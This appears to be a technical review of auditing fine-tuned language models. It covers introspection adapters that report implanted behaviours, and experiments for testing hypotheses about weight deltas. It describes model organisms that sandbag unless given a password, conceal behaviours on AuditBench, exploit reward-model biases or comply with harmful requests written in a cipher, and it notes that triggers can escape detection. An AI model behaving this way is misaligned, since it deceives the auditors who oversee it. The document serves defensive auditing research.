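| Test deltas | Same question, no adapter | 20 questions, no adapter | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rank 1, three-digit code | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.76 |
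| Qwen3-4B, rank 1, invisible character at the start | 1.19 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Qwen3-4B, rank 1, invisible character anywhere | 1.23 | 2.31 | 4.58 |
| Qwen3-4B, rank 64, three-digit code | 1.21 | 1.69 | 4.79 |
| Qwen3-4B, full fine-tuning, three-digit code | 1.13 | 1.39 | 2.75 |
| Gemma3-4B, full fine-tuning, three-digit code | 1.08 | 1.55 | 4.58 |

In the first row, 87 of the 100 answers scored 5, on topics as specific as Duck Dodgers and transposons. Answers to the 20 questions asked with the correct code averaged 4.73, so the adapter did about as well as someone who already had the trigger. The adapter also worked on kinds of triggers that were not in its training data. But it needed many examples. The average score was 3.24 with 72 training deltas and 1.19 with four.

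The adapter had trained only on rank-1 deltas, but it did well on every LoRA rank up to 64. Its results on fully fine-tuned Qwen models were erratic, with 43 answers scoring 1 and 31 scoring 5. These models had learned their topics, since they scored 4.53 on the 20 questions with the code. Gemma's much smaller drop suggests that full fine-tuning isn't an obstacle in itself.

In a second task, each delta came from training on 100 news stories that expanded on one headline, and the adapter had to recover the headline. It scored 4.22 out of 5 on Qwen3-4B. This is a smaller achievement, because summarising a story written by the fine-tuned model scored 3.65. Answers could also get a 5 despite adding details, as one did when it added "over 10,000 spectators" to a headline about a boat race. Another answer scored 2 for saying that a coalition removed uniforms from schools, when the headline was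 about armed officers.

Each adapter had learned to extract one kind of fact from one kind of delta, and neither worked on the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines, and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics, close to the scores without an adapter. Goel and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to training data that was too small and too uniform.

### Introspection adapters

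In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this limit with larger models and more varied training data. They built 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories. Some have an odd habit on every prompt, such as mentioning tidal pools, while others show a habit only after a trigger or only rarely. Some follow a crude rule, such as always choosing the cheapest home. Others play a harmful or a benign role, have a harmful habit hidden among harmless ones, or sandbag, which means they deliberately do badly on certain questions unless the user gives a password.

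They also added a second training stage to discourage invented answers. They held back 10% of the behaviours and trained the adapter on the rest with the objective above. They then sampled its reports on the held-back models, and a language model scored each report's accuracy from 1 to 10. They paired reports so that the better one scored at least 7 and the worse one at least two points lower. They also paired correct descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raised the probability of the better report in each pair relative to the worse one.

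An adapter for Llama 3.3 70B, trained on six of the eight categories, did well on AuditBench, whose models have learned to conceal their behaviours. The investigating agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best method and 44% with the best method that uses a model's internals. The adapter's lead may be smaller than this, because Sheshadri and colleagues had measured 58.0% for their own best tool.

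A harder case was a model trained to exploit supposed biases of reward models, similar to the one on which SVD truncation did poorly. Across 100 general questions, the adapted model described 16 of the 52 biases, even though the adapter had learned to report only one behaviour per model. The unadapted model described two. But no report included the aim behind the biases, which was to get high scores from reward models. Someone could use the list to predict many of the model's answers, but they would need to know that aim to predict the rest.

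Reports on other models were also incomplete. Nine models had learned to obey harmful requests written in a cipher. A summary of the adapter's reports, limited to five guesses, identified the compliance in 57.8% of attempts, but the reports never mentioned the cipher. Ten earlier detection methods had failed on two sandbagging models from the UK AI Security Institute. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' answers described some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. Most of these descriptions copied the form of the training examples, such as answering questions about current events wrongly without a password. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless model of the same size for comparison, and they acknowledge that the adapter may have responded to some unrelated feature of the two models.

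After only the first training stage, the share of correct reports rose with model size, from 37.7% for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Without adapters, it stayed below 10% at every size. However, these tests used new behaviours from categories included in training. In a separate experiment at 14 billion parameters, increasing the number of training categories from one to five raised the share of correct reports on AuditBench from 1.9% to only 10.0%, and adding two more didn't raise it further.

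### Changes that nobody implanted

In all of these experiments, a researcher chose a behaviour and trained a model to have it. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, August 2026) studies changes that may be side effects of fine-tuning. For example, a customer-support model might refuse fewer harmful requests although its training data had nothing to do with refusal.

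They downloaded 213 adapters for Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B from Hugging Face, a public repository of models. They then gave the base and adapted models 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, and a language model scored how far each answer complied, from 1 to 5. The label for category c comes from the change in the average score:

Δe_c = e_c(fine-tuned) − e_c(base)

A rise of at least 0.08 counts as riskier and a fall of at least 0.08 as safer. This threshold makes some labels fragile. The elections category has only 20 requests, so two answers that each score one point higher are enough to change its label from "unchanged" to "riskier".

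They compared two designs. In the standard design, each adapted matrix returns W₀x + ΔWx + BAx for an input x, so the introspection adapter in that matrix responds to x and not directly to what the delta adds. Their delta-aware design replaces the last two terms:

output = W₀x + B₁A₁ norm(W₀x) + B₂A₂ norm(ΔWx)

The function norm rescales a vector to a standard size. A separate path can now respond to the delta's own output, but the delta no longer acts on the model directly, so the model that writes the report isn't quite the fine-tuned model under study. The design also requires ΔWx as a separate quantity, which a LoRA adapter provides automatically.

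The table shows how often each method correctly answered "safer", "unchanged" or "riskier". The probe is a small classifier that reads the fine-tuned model's activations.

| Test (Qwen / Gemma) | Most common training label | Probe | Standard adapter | Delta-aware adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 64.6% / 53.7% | 66.4% / 50.9% | 71.6% / 52.7% | 72.6% / 60.6% |
| Familiar models, new categories | 43.7% / 45.0% | 64.8% / 64.7% | 62.1% / 60.9% | 66.9% / 61.2% |
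| New models, new categories | 48.4% / 51.0% | 45.0% / 47.1% | 47.0% / 43.6% | 56.3% / 51.9% |

In the last row, which is closest to a real audit, the standard adapter was less accurate than always giving the same answer, and the delta-aware one was clearly better only for Qwen. Even that advantage is uncertain, because the test set contained only about 21 models in total. The better results in the middle row may come from recognising familiar models, if a model that has become riskier in one category tends to be riskier in others.

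Yoshida and colleagues accept that these results don't show a practical advantage over a probe. Unlike a probe, though, the adapters can also write a report. Both kinds of adapter wrote better 200- to 300-word accounts of the changes than the fine-tuned models did unaided, and the delta-aware adapters did best for both base models in all three tests. But the same language model wrote the reference accounts and judged the results, and only the adapters had been trained on this format. Scoring each report against the reference accounts for a different fine-tuned model would show how much of the score came from statements that fit almost any model.

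### What a correct report explains

A correct self-report describes behaviour, so it doesn't show where in the model the change is or how it works. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for their external reader of raw weights, which detects statistical correlates of a backdoor rather than its mechanism.

A report can also leave out the conditions for a behaviour, such as the three-digit codes that Goel and colleagues could not recover. They speculate that naming a topic only requires setting off some version of the behaviour, whereas naming the trigger requires working backwards through whatever detects it. The toy example shows why this is plausible.

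An adapter may also report behaviour that came from the base model rather than the delta. Shenoy and colleagues treated each of two AuditBench models as a base, so that its hidden behaviour was present in every model the adapter trained on. The adapter still reported the behaviour in 8% and 10% of answers, although it had never been trained to do so. When a later delta introduced the behaviour instead, the adapter reported it in 22% and 26% of answers. An auditor therefore has to check whether the base model already shows the reported behaviour.

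The adapter may also rely on cues in the training data. Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning can leave a constant trace of its topic in the activations, and an adapter could simply amplify that trace. Goel and colleagues penalised changes to answers when the code was absent, which should weaken such traces. They also kept sentences resembling the headlines out of their news stories. Shenoy and colleagues filtered or rewrote many of the training answers that named the behaviour. They added ordinary conversations to some datasets and, for behaviours with a trigger, examples in which a wrong trigger has no effect. These controls make it less likely that the adapters rely on a simple trace, but they don't establish what the adapters do use. Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapter interprets weights or activations.

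Some evidence suggests that the information is easy to reach. In Shenoy and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed vector at a single layer made correct reports 2.38 times as common, and a rank-1 adapter in one layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues also applied the unembedding matrix to the middle layers of a model that habitually added safety warnings. Words related to the habit appeared there even without the adapter, but faded before the output. With the adapter, they persisted to the last layer. This is only one example, but it suggests that the adapter strengthens a signal already present.

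Activation patching partly explains how a model produces its report. Yoshida and colleagues took pairs of fine-tuned models, one safer and one riskier, and made each begin its answer with "I became slightly". Copying activations between the two affected the next word most when the activations came from the frozen weights of late MLP layers. This locates where the model chooses between "safer" and "riskier" in its report, but the model may use a different mechanism to refuse or obey harmful requests.

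Plausible guessing is harder to exclude. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), a general-purpose language model without special training read a network's weights and named its classes largely from prior knowledge of public datasets. Guessing can't explain Goel and colleagues' 87 close matches, but it could explain some reports about common vices. Shenoy and colleagues found that their adapters often report behaviours from the training set when the model has none of them, especially when applied to the base model. Including the benign roles in the training mix also lowered the rate of correct AuditBench reports from 40.5% to 25.6%, possibly because it made the adapter less likely to report anything harmful. Only one of the eight mixtures they compared left those roles out, so chance may explain part of the gap.

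*Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows, for small networks that store images, that readers trained on weights in one coordinate system may not work on equivalent weights written in another. An introspection adapter avoids one form of this problem because the model runs the product BA, so the choice of factors makes no difference. The adapter would probably still fail if someone reordered the neurons in a fine-tuned model's MLP layers, because its own matrices were trained for the original order.

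### From a report to a hypothesis

Even an unreliable report can be useful as a hypothesis. Shenoy and colleagues collect many reports on each model, group those that describe the same habit, and reduce them to five guesses. The guesses still need testing, because the top one can be wrong even when the list contains the correct answer. In one list for a cipher model, the correct guess, that the model complies uncritically with requests, came second. The first guess was that the model plays down medical emergencies, which they identify as a common hallucination of the adapter.

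Suppose the umbrella model produces a similar list, with "I recommend umbrellas" and "I play down medical emergencies" at the top. The researcher can first run the adapter on the base model and on unrelated fine-tunes. If the medical claim is just as frequent there, it probably comes from the adapter rather than the fine-tuning. The researcher then removes the adapter, since it changes the model, and asks the base and fine-tuned models questions about weather and about symptoms. If only the fine-tuned model mentions umbrellas, and neither model plays down the symptoms, the results support only the umbrella claim. The weather questions can then be used for patching and ablation, which need inputs that produce the behaviour.

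Asking the model to check its own claims can narrow a long list but can't replace these tests. Shenoy and colleagues also trained an adapter on yes-or-no questions, and it was over 90% accurate at judging whether the model had a given behaviour. If it were wrong 10% of the time on both true and false claims, and a researcher asked about 20 behaviours of which one was real, the model would on average answer yes to 0.9 real behaviours and 1.9 false ones. Only about a third of its yes answers would be right.

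A backdoored model's description of its own change may identify the behaviour but not the trigger, which researchers could then search for. Goel and colleagues point out that past competitions mostly asked participants to find the trigger for a known behaviour, and that automated searches often did well. If the description says that the model was trained on the NBA, for example, a researcher could search for inputs that make basketball terms more likely in the model's answers to unrelated questions.

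A researcher can also use a list of reports to form a hypothesis that is not in any of them. The reward-model exploiter described 16 biases, including one that it had never been trained to exploit and had picked up by generalising from the others. A researcher who suspected that the biases shared the aim of pleasing reward models could invent another bias, tell the model that reward models favour it, and see whether the model's answers change.

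## Which experiments could confirm or refute a hypothesis about a delta?

A hypothesis about a delta can come from the model's report on itself, a singular component with a large singular value, or a small circuit. Testing the hypothesis requires an experiment that could refute it. Such experiments are easy to get wrong, because different mechanisms often produce the same result, and a false hypothesis can pass for reasons unrelated to the delta.

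### The order of work

1. State at least two rival hypotheses.
2. Write down in numbers what each one predicts, and look for experiments on which the predictions differ.
3. Fix the measure, the number of prompts and the threshold for a pass.
4. Run the models on prompts that played no part in forming the hypotheses.
5. Intervene on the delta and on the activations it reads.
6. Report every result, including the tests that the favoured hypothesis failed.

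The predictions and thresholds come before the results because a researcher who has seen the results can usually find some measure that supports the favoured hypothesis. The backdoor search in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* follows most of these steps. Masiak and colleagues split their prompts into separate sets for scoring units, eliminating units and testing the final circuit, and they fixed the circuit sizes in advance. If the intact model shows the backdoor too rarely, they draw no conclusion. If no proper subset of the candidate units passes the tests, they report no circuit rather than relaxing the tests.

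Swadha and colleagues wrote down their pass criteria before the household-game experiments, and they report missing two. The first was that a document alone would recover at least 80% of the adapter's gain, but documents from the repeated sessions with the adapter averaged 71%. The second was that these sessions would beat the same sessions without an adapter by five percentage points. Instead, the sessions with the adapter scored two points lower, with a 95% interval from 7.6 points lower to 3.8 higher. Without the second result, a reader would probably have credited the adapter with the whole 71%.

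### Predicting mention rates

Suppose a researcher has two hypotheses about the umbrella model. The first is a constant push, where the delta adds 3 to the "umbrella" logit on every prompt. The second is a gated push, where the increase depends on weather content, so it is 3 on questions like the Oslo one and 0.2 on questions like the cooking one. The researcher plans to count mentions of umbrellas in replies to 200 new weather prompts and 200 new cooking prompts.

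The weather prompts can't distinguish between the hypotheses. If the base model mentions an umbrella in 1% of its replies to them, both hypotheses predict about 17%, or 34 mentions. The predictions differ for the cooking prompts, and the size of the difference depends on how often the base model mentions umbrellas there. The table treats each reply as a single choice between mentioning an umbrella and not mentioning one.

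| Base model's mention rate, cooking | Expected mentions in 200, constant push | Expected mentions in 200, gated push | Chance of no mentions, constant push | Chance of no mentions, gated push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 34 | 2.4 | almost 0 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.24 | 2% | 78% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 67% | 98% |

Suppose none of the 200 cooking replies mentions an umbrella. The 95% upper bound on the true rate is then about 1.5%, the value of p that solves (1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05. (For n prompts without a mention, 3/n is a good approximation.) In the last row, the constant push predicts a rate of only 0.2%, which is below this bound, so the result doesn't refute it. With 200 prompts, finding no mentions is evidence against the constant push only if the base rate is above roughly 1 in 1,300.

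The researcher should therefore measure the base rate first. If it is too low, the researcher can use cooking prompts on which umbrellas are more likely to come up, such as questions about barbecues. It is usually better to give both models the same prompts, each followed by the same opening of a reply, such as "You will also need an", and compare the log-odds of "umbrella" as the next word. The researcher could then divide the average rise in log-odds on cooking prompts by the average rise on weather prompts. This ratio should be 1 if the push is constant and 0.07 if it is gated. The researcher might decide in advance that a ratio below 0.25 refutes the constant push, a ratio above 0.75 refutes the gated push, and anything in between refutes both as stated.

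Some cooking prompts should also name cities, and some weather prompts should leave them out, so that a city detector isn't mistaken for a weather detector.

### Interventions that separate the hypotheses

A ratio near 0 is also consistent with a delta that adds a constant vector, which a frozen later layer uses only on weather questions. Outputs alone can't distinguish this from a gate in the delta, so the researcher has to intervene on the model. The table gives the predicted rise in the umbrella logit for weather questions, then for cooking questions, separated by a slash.

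| Test | Constant push | Constant push, gated by a later layer | Gated push |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | +3 / +3 | +3 / 0 | +3 / +0.2 |
| Replace the delta's output with its average vector | +3 / +3 | +3 / 0 | +1.6 / +1.6 |
| Remove the weather direction from the delta's input | +3 / +3 | +3 / 0 | +1.4 / +1.4 |
| Give the delta the Oslo activation on the cooking prompt | cooking stays at +3 | cooking stays at 0 | cooking rises from +0.2 to +3 |
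| Install a hand-built delta in the base model | a fixed vector (0, 3, 0) matches | a fixed vector (0, 0, 3) matches | only a delta with a detector matches |

The direction removed in the ablation should come from somewhere other than the delta. Removing a rank-1 delta's own detector direction from its input always makes the delta add nothing, whatever the detector responds to, so the test can't refute the hypothesis. For example, the researcher can instead subtract the base model's average activation on cooking prompts from its average on weather prompts. With one prompt of each kind, this gives (1, 0, 0.5) − (0, 1, 0.1) = (1, −1, 0.4). Removing that direction from both activations makes them identical, at about (0.44, 0.56, 0.28), so a gated delta adds the same 1.4 to both logits.

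Where the researcher inserts the weather activation also matters. If it replaces the whole residual stream on the cooking prompt, a gate in a later layer opens too, and the umbrella logit rises whether or not the gate is in the delta. If only the delta receives it, the frozen layers still process a cooking question. Restricting the swap to the delta is easy with a LoRA adapter, because the program computes W₀h and ΔWh separately and can use a different h for each. When the delta changes many matrices, the researcher has to make the swap in all of them.

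### A delta written by hand

The most demanding test is to construct a delta from the hypothesis alone, add it to the base model's weights and compare the result with the fine-tuned model. The researcher may use the base model's activations but may not copy numbers from the trained delta.

For the gated push, a simple detector is the weather direction (1, −1, 0.4) multiplied by 1.25, paired with the writer (0, 2, 0). Together they raise the umbrella logit by 3 on the Oslo question, as they should. But they lower it by 2.4 on the cooking question, where the trained delta raises it by 0.2, and by about 1.1 on the question about packing for Bergen, where the trained delta raises it by 1.4. Counting umbrella mentions on the cooking prompts would probably not have revealed the error there, because umbrellas are very rare in recipes with either change to the logit.

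The researcher might then look for the shortest detector that gives the right readings on both questions, 1.5 for Oslo and 0.1 for cooking. That detector is about (1.20, 0.04, 0.60). The Oslo and cooking questions no longer count as tests, since the researcher used their answers to choose the detector. The Bergen question is still a test, and the new delta raises its umbrella logit by 1.5, close to the true 1.4. The report should include both attempts, because a match on the second try is weaker evidence than a match on the first.

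The researcher can also compare the hand-built delta with the fine-tuned one under interventions. If their outputs agree when both are given the same altered activations, that is stronger evidence than agreement on ordinary prompts. The researcher could score the comparison by the effect recovered, with the hand-built delta as the explanation.

We found no published study that builds a delta this way for an ordinary fine-tuned language model and tests it against the real delta. The closest work edits single facts and is discussed below.

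### Controls

Each of these tests needs a control, and the simplest is to repeat the test on a random part of equal size. A researcher who removes the weather direction from the delta's input should also try removing random directions and check that the delta still responds differently to weather and cooking. If it doesn't, the original effect may come from general damage. This control is especially important when a circuit contains most of an adapter's units, because removing almost any set that large will stop the behaviour.

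Testing a method on the wrong adapter can reveal whether it gives the same answer whatever delta it receives. For the umbrella model, the researcher would repeat the whole analysis on the delta that makes the model recommend aprons. As we saw earlier with the skill documents, a reader can appear to do well with the right adapter and do no worse with a wrong one.

To test whether studying the delta added anything, a researcher can ask someone who has seen only the weather questions and umbrella replies to write down predictions, then score them on the same prompts. Swadha and colleagues ran a version of this control, in which an agent wrote documents to help the base model play household games. The base model won 58% of games with documents based on the adapter, 59% when the agent had instead read ten examples of expert play, and 11% when the agent had seen only the task description. The agent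 evidently needed information about good play, but ten examples supplied it as well as the adapter did.

Retraining the delta with other random seeds shows whether a conclusion holds beyond a single training run. In the single-layer Gemma models of Masiak and colleagues, the circuit's share of the adapter ranged from 6.7% to 55.8% over five seeds. Removing the circuit preserved 93% of the adapter's gain in instruction-following with the best seed and none with the worst. For the umbrella model, we would expect the ratio of cooking to weather effects to be similar across seeds, though the individual directions might differ.

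Researchers can test the procedure itself on model organisms whose mechanism is known. One researcher builds some umbrella models with a constant push and others with a gate, and a colleague who doesn't know which is which applies all the tests. This exposes a procedure that finds a gate in every model. Masiak and colleagues used planted backdoors this way, and their study also included twin models trained without restricting where the backdoor could form. In the twins, 11% of the typical circuit fell in the region used for planting, close to the 12.5% expected by chance, so the search doesn't simply favour that region.

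The benchmark InterpBench (Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides partly synthetic transformers for evaluating interpretability methods, although Masiak and colleagues think that models with known circuits have so far not been very realistic. They also cite the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that sparse autoencoder features locate causal variables only about as well as raw neurons. Neither benchmark is designed for weight deltas. The AuditBench models from earlier sections are fine-tuned, but their answer key covers behaviour rather than mechanism.

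### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Inserting a whole activation gives the delta a vector that the model computes on some prompt. Researchers often patch only the part of an activation along one direction, to learn what that direction represents. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can affect the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

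The paper's smallest example is a network that turns a number x into the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, which equals x. The first entry does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is zero for every input. The third carries x to the output.

Suppose x is 1 and the researcher patches in the activation for x = 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0). The two hidden vectors differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along (1, 1, 0) is (2, 2, 0). The patched vector is therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5. The patch has this effect because the direction combines the first entry, which differs between the two runs, with the second, through which ordinary inputs never affect the output. The result can therefore wrongly suggest that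 the patched direction carries x.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on a name-completion task like the earlier one about Juana and Kristi. If Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands someone some milk, the model should name Mary as the recipient. They trained a direction in one MLP layer to carry the order of the two names. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in logits, by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP activation made the preference slightly stronger. In the residual stream, a trained direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and by 127.5% after a similar removal. They also found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random matrices,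 so finding one is poor evidence that the layer had learned anything relevant.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They apply the removal check to the third entry of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along this part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would wrongly reject the third entry.

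This counterexample works only if the shortened vector keeps its own length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the standard patching formula requires, brings the output back to 5, but the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) then passes the check too. Without rescaling, both directions fail, and the misleading one gives an output of 2.6. The check gives both directions the same result either way, so this network is too small to settle whether the check works.

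Wu and colleagues' objection to the measurements in GPT-2 seems stronger. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction, and they read the low figure as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also point out that a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a roughly 50% reduction in the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues defend that measure because several components often contribute to one signal, so a component can matter without changing the answer by itself. A researcher can avoid this dispute by reporting both the change in logits and the share of answers that change.

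Wu and colleagues also ask researchers to train directions on many examples and test them on different ones. Makelov and colleagues did this in their experiment with names, but in a second experiment they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. They advise patching in the residual stream and looking for evidence beyond the final output.

For a rank-1 delta, the researcher can patch along the delta's detector, the one input direction that affects the delta's output. The patch's effect on that output then can't come from a difference along an unrelated direction. If the researcher instead patches along a direction trained to make the model mention umbrellas, the effect could come from such a difference.

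### Ablations that other components make up for

Ablation can also mislead by making an important part look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a language model with 7 billion parameters and measured the logit of the model's preferred answer to factual prompts. After some ablations, a later attention layer contributed more to that logit, and late MLP layers, which normally lower it, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they reversed about 70% of the drop in the logit. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

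Suppose one piece of an umbrella delta adds 3 to the logit directly, and later layers make up for 70% of the loss when that piece is removed. The logit then falls by only 0.9, so a researcher who required a fall of at least 1.5 would reject a correct hypothesis. Removing a piece can still give good evidence that it matters if the logit falls a lot, but a small fall is weak evidence that it doesn't.

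In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that compensation also occurs when a single attention head is ablated, on ordinary text and in several families of models. The compensation was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens, sometimes exceeding the effect that the ablation removed. A researcher therefore can't correct for compensation by multiplying every ablation result by the same factor.

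Part of the compensation doesn't come from any later head or MLP layer. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual-stream vector by a scale S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller scale S′ and the remaining logits grow:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct effect

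For example, suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02·15 − 1.02·0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for 30% of the compensation they measured. The effect also depends on the type of ablation. For one head that shows it well, the scale shrank on 91% of the tokens they examined when they replaced the head's output with one from other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros.

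The researcher can check whether later layers compensate for an ablated piece of the delta by holding the outputs and scaling of all those layers fixed during the ablation. This gives the piece's direct effect, to compare with its total effect. The direct effect can't replace the total, because it also leaves out any useful processing of the piece's output by later layers. Ablating the whole delta avoids the problem, because the result is the base model.

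### Where a habit is and where an edit works

A hand-built delta can succeed in a layer that the trained delta doesn't use. The evidence comes from ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues (2022) for changing one fact in a language model, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They first located facts with a form of activation patching. ROME then adds a rank-1 matrix to an MLP layer's output matrix. With this change, the layer turns a typical activation for "Eiffel Tower" into an output vector that makes the model answer "Rome", while its outputs for other activations change as little as possible. The second umbrella detector above was built in much the same way.

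Successfully editing a fact in a layer doesn't show that the fact was stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that edits also work in layers where, according to patching, the fact is not stored. Makelov and colleagues suggest that an edit can activate a dormant pathway, which creates a new route to the output in a layer that had no part in recalling the fact. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they closely imitated ROME's edits by changing the activations along one direction. When they removed the part of that direction that the output matrix ignores, the imitation lost almost all of its effect. They don't consider such an edit faulty, since its purpose is to change the model.

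The explanation accounts for edits that work in unexpected places. It doesn't prove that the original patching located the facts correctly.

Suppose a hand-built delta in layer 20 reproduces the umbrella model's habit. This shows that the proposed detector and writer would be enough to produce the habit in layer 20, but the trained delta may act in layer 12. To find out where it acts, the researcher has to remove parts of the trained delta or keep only certain parts. A developer who only wants to suppress the habit may succeed by editing a layer that contributes nothing to it.

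### How much a pass is worth

Passing a test should raise confidence in a hypothesis only to the extent that rival hypotheses were likely to fail it. In the last row of the mention-rate table, finding no umbrellas in 200 cooking replies has a probability of 98% under the gated push and 67% under the constant push. A researcher who had thought the two equally likely should now give the gated push a probability of 59%. If the base rate of umbrella mentions were 1 in 1,000, the same result would raise that probability from 50% to 98%.

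One could rank the tests by this standard as follows, from strongest to weakest. The ranking is a judgement, and it could change with different rival hypotheses.

| Test passed | Why it counts | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A hand-built delta predicts the logit changes on unfamiliar prompts | The hypothesis has to supply every number, and a wrong detector rarely matches on varied prompts | The trained delta may use another layer or route |
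| A weather activation at the delta's input raises the cooking logit | Both kinds of constant push predict no change, and the activation is one the model really computes | Something else in the activation may open the gate |
| Replacing the delta's output with its average removes the selectivity | Both kinds of constant push predict no change | The test doesn't identify what opens the gate |
| Removing the weather direction removes the selectivity, and removing random directions doesn't | It connects the gate to a named concept | A related concept may share the direction |
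| Patching along a trained direction changes the answer | The direction can affect the output | The patch may use a dormant pathway |
| Mention rates match the prediction | It confirms the description of the behaviour | Many mechanisms predict the same rates |

These rankings depend on the controls. An ablation without a random comparison would rank last, and a hand-built delta is much weaker evidence if the researcher kept adjusting it until it matched.

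### Passing every test and failing on new inputs

Suppose the second hand-built delta has passed every test on weather, cooking and packing questions. A user then asks what to bring to an outdoor concert, and the base model's activation is (0, 0, 1.5). The trained detector (1, 0, 1) reads 1.5, so the umbrella logit rises by 3, as much as for the Oslo question. The hand-built detector reads 0.9, so the predicted rise is only 1.8. If the base model gives "umbrella" a 1% chance, the hypothesis predicts that fine-tuning raises it to about 6%, but the fine-tuned model gives 17%.

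The interpretation could also be wrong, because the third entry of the activation might represent outdoor plans instead of weather. The weather questions involved outdoor plans a little, and the cooking questions hardly at all. We can't tell from these prompts whether weather or outdoor plans gate the delta, since none had a high value for one without the other.

More prompts of the same kinds would not have revealed this. *Causal Abstraction* and related work define a match over all inputs, but as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes, researchers usually estimate interchange accuracy from a random sample because testing every input is impractical. Sampling can also miss rare behaviour. If a second habit appears on one prompt in 10,000, a sample of 400 prompts has a 96% chance of missing it, and the researcher would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at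 least once.

With a hand-built delta, a researcher can search for such failures directly. They can run a large and varied collection of text through the base model, compute what the trained and hand-built deltas would each add, and read the passages where the two differ most. They don't need to know in advance what kind of prompt to look for, and a passage about an outdoor concert would stand out. But the search covers only the text in the collection, so it could miss a trigger that someone deliberately made unlike ordinary text.
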